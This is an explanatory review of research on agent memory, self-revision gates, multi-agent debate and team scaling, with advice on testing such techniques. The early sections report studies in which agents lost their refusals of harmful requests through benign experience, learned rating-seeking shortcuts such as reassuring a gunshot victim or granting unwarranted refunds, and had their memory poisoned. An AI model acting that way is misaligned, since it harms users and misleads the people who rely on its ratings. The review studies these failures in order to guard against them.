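An accurate, current lesson can still make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents experience from harmless web and household tasks, then tested whether they would carry out harmful requests. With this experience, all seven models carried out a larger share of the requests on all three tests. On BrowserART, a safety test for web agents, the share rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o.

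In a version where the agent kept adding experience as it worked, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests in BrowserART. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%, almost the same as before any experience was added, so the longer prompt was not the main cause of the increase. Retrieving more entries at once also made GPT-4o less safe on another test, even though every entry came from a harmless task.

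Experience from harmless tasks mostly teaches an agent how to finish tasks and rarely when to refuse them. The sequence "open, then place" is useful for putting away groceries, but it also helps with a dangerous household request. Some entries only helped the agent format its commands correctly, which let it complete harmful tasks it had previously failed at. This was the main cause in 39% of the cases where Claude 4.5 Sonnet became unsafe on the household test, so some of its earlier safety came from failing to complete the task.

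Adding refusals to the memory reduced unsafe behaviour but also made agents refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent, using Qwen3-Coder-480B, that spent three rounds collecting strategies from attempts to fix real software bugs. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

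Agents can also learn from memory to take shortcuts that earn good ratings but serve people badly. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Leading models took such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the results do not show how often agents learn such shortcuts in ordinary use.

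A simulated customer-service agent learned a harmful lesson from its own conversations. The researchers tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds, and its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which apparently taught it that refunds earn high ratings. The test was small, but it suggests that one well-rated mistake can be enough to change an agent's behaviour. Outsiders can also plant harmful entries in an agent's memory.

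### Keeping a memory reliable

These failures suggest that a system should keep the evidence for each lesson, as WikiTrace does, and record which lessons were in the prompt during each run. If a lesson proves wrong, a developer can then find the trajectories it may have influenced and exclude them when the system writes new lessons.

Each entry also needs a date and, if it concerns a tool, the tool's version. These labels alone do little to make an agent more careful. In tests by Xu and colleagues, adding the version to a memory file reduced the performance loss from outdated experience only from 27 to 20 percentage points. The surrounding software should act on the labels instead. When a tool changes, the software can withhold lessons that mention it until someone rechecks them.

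An expiry date works better as a reminder to recheck an entry than as a trigger for deleting it, because lessons go out of date at different rates. A lesson about where Python's `range()` stops could remain right for decades, while the name of a field could change tomorrow. To recheck a lesson about creating calendar events, the system could create an event in a test account and read back what the service saved. Regular checks like this can also catch unannounced changes.

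A developer should also run the same tasks several times with the stored memory and several times with an empty one. Repeated runs without memory show how much results vary by chance. The tasks should include harmful requests that the agent ought to refuse and harmless ones that look suspicious, since ordinary task scores don't show whether the agent has stopped refusing harmful requests. The developer should repeat the test as the memory grows, because the customer-service agent passed its early tests and failed later ones.

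Finally, the system should save regular copies of the memory so that a developer can restore an earlier version. None of these studies tested rollback, but the way errors return suggests that it should cover saved conversations as well as lessons. If a developer deleted only the customer-service agent's lesson that refunds earn high ratings, the agent could learn it again from the saved conversation. Restoring the memory from round 50 would remove both. It would also remove everything useful the agent had learned since, so the developer could add back later lessons that the faulty one had not influenced.

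## Choosing, combining and abandoning the techniques

A gate is a rule for deciding, case by case, whether to run an extra step such as a revision or a debate. A good gate would keep most of the repairs, avoid most of the harm and save computation on the cases it skips.

### Gates for revision

In his audit of open models, Zhang trained gates that decide whether a model revises its first answer. Each gate is trained on labelled examples to predict whether a revision would repair the answer or spoil it. It uses signals that are available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer is in a readable format. A rule that compares the first answer with the revision and picks one would have more information, but it would save no computation because the model would have to write every revision.

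Zhang's formula for the value of a gate implies a simple test for each case. Revision is worthwhile if

chance of a repair > λ × chance of a spoiled answer + cost of the revision,

where λ is again the weight on a spoiled answer, and the cost is a fraction of what a repair is worth. Suppose the chances are 10% and 3%, and the cost is 1%. With λ = 1, the right side is 4% and the system should revise. With λ = 4, it is 13% and the system should keep the first answer.

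The gates had very uneven results.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2 points, or about 170 of the 3,270 questions. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, it missed a gain of 27.6 points. Llama-3.1-8B's gain between the first and last columns came almost entirely from revision itself, not from the gate. A gate therefore has to beat both simpler policies. Zhang also had a program choose among the three policies for each model and task, and its choice scored below the unrevised answers in 10 of 82 cases.

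Zhang calls these results exploratory. He could not match every saved result to the settings that produced it, or confirm that the gate's threshold was chosen without using the test questions. If they were used, the gate's scores would be too high. The records also show that three gates revised every answer, so their accuracy should match that of always revising, but it doesn't. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is a good reason to try a gate, but weak evidence of how much it would help.

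### Gates for debate

Disagreement between independent answers is an obvious reason to start a debate. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested this signal in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, using two models of about 8 billion parameters. They compared a single answer, a vote over three answers and a two-agent debate on 300 MuSiQue questions, which require facts from several passages. For either model, choosing the best method for each question with hindsight would have scored about 14 points higher than using the best one throughout. Part of that gap is luck, because even three runs of the same method would succeed on somewhat different questions.

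With their gate, a vote came first, and a debate started only if all three answers differed. The table shows how debate changed the voted answers of Llama 3.1 8B, with recovery and harm rates calculated from the published figures.

| First three answers | Questions | Vote right | Debate repaired | Debate spoiled | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 | 28% | 27% |
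| Two the same | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 | 25% | 40% |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 | 26% | 17% |

Debate was safe when all three answers differed, mainly because the vote was right on only 12 of those 74 questions, which left few correct answers to spoil. But the recovery rate was almost the same in every row, so disagreement did not predict which errors debate could repair. Of the 47 questions that debate repaired, 31 had at least two matching answers, and the gate skipped them all. (The abstract describes these 31 votes as unanimous, but only 17 were.) A gate based only on disagreement could not have separated these 31 questions from the 35 in the same two rows that debate spoiled.

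The gate got four more questions right than debating every question with Llama, and five more than voting alone with Ministral 3 8B. These gains of 1.3 and 1.7 points were not statistically significant, even when Hu and colleagues combined them. At their prices, 10,000 questions cost about $13 with voting and $32 with debate. Voting on every question and then debating a quarter of them would cost about $21. (Their own estimate of $16 is too low for a system that runs both methods on that quarter.)

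They also tried to find the hidden errors by asking Llama to give one reason its unanimous answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change or keep it. The model changed all 127 answers, including the 66 right ones, so its decisions didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It may have done this because they asked only for a reason against the answer.

A model's confidence is a signal that takes less compute to obtain, because it needs only one answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a leading agent first solves the problem alone. The software then checks the probabilities of the tokens in the agent's final answer. If they show too much uncertainty, another agent criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If the uncertainty is still too high, a helper agent offers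 hints, and after that an "expert" agent may give advice.

On the 500 problems of MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% with a single answer, 86.4% with a vote over seven answers and 87.2% with this system. The system solved only four more problems than voting, but it used about 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for voting. With GPT-4.1-mini, it solved two more problems than voting, and the reduction in tokens was similar. The evidence that the system uses fewer tokens is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Stricter confidence thresholds raised the share of problems that GPT-4.1-mini sent to other agents from 21% to 43%, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

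This gate misses confident errors, and 14.5% of answers in the highest confidence group were still wrong. Yoa and colleagues accept these errors in exchange for saving computation, and argue that helpers built from the same model would often make the same mistake as the leader. In other failures, the leader agreed with a correct criticism but did not produce the right answer.

Agreement between two different models may be better evidence that an answer is right than one model's confidence. In *HCP-MAD*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B each question and accepted the answer if the two agreed. If the models disagreed, they debated, and if they still disagreed, a larger group voted. On MMLU's academic questions, the two models agreed at once on 80% of questions, and 92% of those answers were right. Debate settled another 14% of questions, with 64% accuracy,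 and the vote settled the rest, with 62% accuracy.

Debating the agreed answers too would have doubled the tokens and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Using two copies of one model instead of two different models lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8%. Going straight to the larger vote without a debate gave 83.6% on MMLU and used more than three times as many tokens, but it did slightly better on GPQA's science questions. Even with different models, the gate missed many errors, since the two models had immediately agreed on nearly half of the wrong answers on MMLU.

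A gate that limits debate to low-confidence cases can also prevent some of the errors debate introduces. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether one statement in an essay supported another, attacked it or did neither. Debating all 2,407 pairs of statements improved 249 labels and made 236 worse. Debating only the 332 pairs where the model's confidence was 70% or lower improved 84 and made 48 worse. If both tests used the same debates, debating the other 2,075 pairs improved 165 labels and made 188 worse.

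Some of that improvement may come from the judge, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Labelling the pairs directly, it had a macro-F1 of 0.578, compared with 0.585 for the gated debate. Baba and Chudziak chose the 70% threshold on the same pairs they used for the comparison, so even this small lead may be overstated.

### Combining techniques

Combining two techniques makes sense when each supplies something the other lacks. For example, memory can carry advice from a reflection to later tasks. Researchers test such combinations by removing one part at a time.

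In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen3 model learned a grid game by making an attempt, reflecting on it and trying again. The model learned more slowly when the system could not store reflections between games. Replacing the reflection with a general instruction to try again also slowed learning, and the model ended with a much lower score.

How well other systems perform also depends on how they process their memories. *HeLa-Mem* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about long conversations. Removing the agent that condenses related memories into general knowledge lowered its score from 34.7% to 29.9%. Removing the mechanism for forgetting made little difference, but the test conversations, at about 300 turns, may have been too short to show its effect. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), replacing an organised memory with a plain store of past experiences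 lowered the success rate by 15 to 19 points in three subject areas. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) kept a library of skills but removed part of the training that taught the agent to reflect, which lowered its score on one test from 45.9 to 43.7.

Removing one part at a time can hide an overlap between parts. Suppose a critic and a memory would each prevent the same 10 failures in 100 tasks. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both causes 10 more failures. A developer should test four versions, with neither part, only the critic, only the memory, and both. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) did this for summaries of successes and reflections on failures in household tasks. Each helped alone, and the two together worked best. The developer should also compare the system with a simpler method at the same budget, because a system can depend on all its parts and still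 be a poor use of computation.

Parts that help separately can also interfere with each other. When Wang and colleagues added checked lessons to a system that already retrieved trajectories, its success rate fell. Sharing one memory among several agents is risky too, because if they all read the same wrong lesson, they are likely to make the same mistake, and a vote or debate will be less likely to expose it. Keeping stored lessons out of one agent's prompt would be a simple way to preserve an independent answer, although none of these studies tested this.

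### When extra agents do harm

The debates described so far mostly concern single questions. On longer tasks, a team also has to divide the work and pass on information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and prompts and a matched limit on total steps. The table gives averages over nine models on four of the paper's six benchmarks. The worst team's scores are calculated from published percentage changes.

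| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 56% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can research different parts of a question at the same time. A team is a poor fit for crafting a wall in Minecraft, which a single agent did by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages to each other used up steps that a single agent could have spent on the task.

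Extra agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the office tasks are an exception and the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. On real software bugs, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than a single agent, but each result is based on only 20 bugs.

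Kim and colleagues also argue that a central coordinator stops mistakes from spreading, and report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The task failure rate rose far less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The independent teams joined their outputs without voting, so their poor results are weak evidence about majority voting.

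Measures of efficiency can make a large team look better than it is. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. But a developer pays for the total, and eight agents can cost several times as much as one even if each uses fewer tokens than a single agent would.

### A decision procedure

The following procedure draws on the evidence about all three techniques, but no study has tested it as a whole. It starts with a single model and the best available prompt, and adds a step only when measurements justify it.

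1. Is there an outside check? If a test or tool can expose errors, run it and revise only the outputs that fail. If not, look for a way to create one, such as a search for sources.
2. Is accuracy below the break-even? Measure recovery and harm on labelled cases. If accuracy is above the break-even, do not revise every answer, but consider a gate.
3. Does the method beat a vote at equal budget? If it does not, use the vote, or a single answer if the vote gains too little. For work that has no single answer to vote on, compare the method with choosing the best of several drafts.
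4. Do similar tasks recur in a stable setting? If they do, test a memory against an empty one. If the setting changes, store ways of checking a result and recheck any details that may be out of date.
5. What does a spoiled answer cost? Use this to set λ. If a mistake would be serious or impossible to undo, require a person's approval, even if the technique raises average accuracy.

A coding agent with tests can check its work, so it should revise only the programs that fail. Tests can miss faults, so a separate critic is worth trying on the programs that pass, if it finds enough real faults to justify its false alarms. Debating which program is correct adds little when tests can show this. Memory is likely to help with build commands and project conventions, which recur and are easy to check. The main danger is a revision that passes a narrow test but breaks something else, so the agent should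 save each working version and run the full set of tests before replacing it.

A question-answering service with no checker needs more caution. Suppose it gets 850 of 1,000 questions right, with a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 4%. Revising every answer should repair 45 of the wrong answers and spoil 34 of the right ones, a small gain, because the service's 85% accuracy is below the break-even of about 88%. If a spoiled answer is twice as bad as a repair is good, the same revision does more harm than good. The service should test a vote next, then a pair of different models that debate only when they disagree. It should not store lessons based on its own verdicts, because it has no reliable way to tell which answers were right. Where errors would be serious, it should check answers against sources or have a person check them, even when the models agree.

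An agent that uses web tools that change over time can often check its own work by reading back what a service has saved, as in the calendar tests described earlier. Its memory should include that check, and the software should supply the current documentation with each request. Reading back the result comes too late for a payment or a sent message, so the agent should get the details approved before it acts. A single agent is the sensible default when each step depends on the one before. A team is worth testing if the work divides cleanly, such as comparing prices on ten separate sites.

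### When to stop using a technique

A developer can test a technique by running the system with and without it on the same cases. Only the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong affect the result. If the technique had no overall effect, it would be as likely to have corrected the answer in each of these cases as to have made it wrong.

Suppose a technique corrects 15 wrong answers and spoils 9 right ones in a trial of 300 cases. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but 24 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. In a trial of 3,000 cases, 150 corrected answers and 90 spoiled ones give the same gain, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 7,000 trials. At these rates, a developer needs about 1,600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

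Baba and Chudziak's figures show the same contrast. Debating every pair produced 249 improvements and 236 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.6). The gated debate produced 84 improvements and 48 losses, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.002), although this p-value is too low because Baba and Chudziak chose the threshold after seeing the results. A developer should choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another.

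A large p-value does not show that a technique is useless, since the trial may have been too small. It is more useful to estimate the range of gains that fit the data, which is roughly

(repairs − spoiled answers ± 1.96 × √(repairs + spoiled answers)) / number of cases.

The range runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 5.2 in the trial of 300 cases, and from a gain of 1.0 to a gain of 3.0 in the trial of 3,000. Before the trial, the developer should decide on the smallest gain that would justify the extra computation and delay. The developer should keep the technique if the whole range is above that threshold and drop it if the whole range is below. If the range includes the threshold, the developer can collect more cases and use the simpler system in the meantime.

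This rule can justify dropping a technique that does no measurable harm. Debating every pair of statements added 0.5 points, with a range from −1.3 to +2.3. If that debate had to add three points to be worth using, we could drop it without a larger trial, because the whole range is below three.

A technique that clearly improves accuracy may still be worth abandoning if the answers it spoils do more harm than its repairs do good. In the trial of 3,000 cases, it repaired 150 answers and spoiled 90. If each spoiled answer is twice as bad as a repair is good, the harm exceeds the benefit by the equivalent of 30 repairs. The developer should therefore apply the weight λ to the counts before judging the result, and look at the worst spoiled answers individually.

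A trial of stored memory needs several versions of the memory, each built from different practice tasks, to give a better idea of how much the results vary. If 3,000 tasks all use the same set of lessons, one unusually good or bad lesson can affect hundreds of them, so their results are not independent.

The rates can change after the trial, especially when the developer replaces the model, changes the prompt or adds a new kind of task. A stronger model may no longer make the errors that the technique corrected. The developer can watch for such changes by continuing to run both versions on a small random sample of real cases and having people or tests check the cases where the answers differ.
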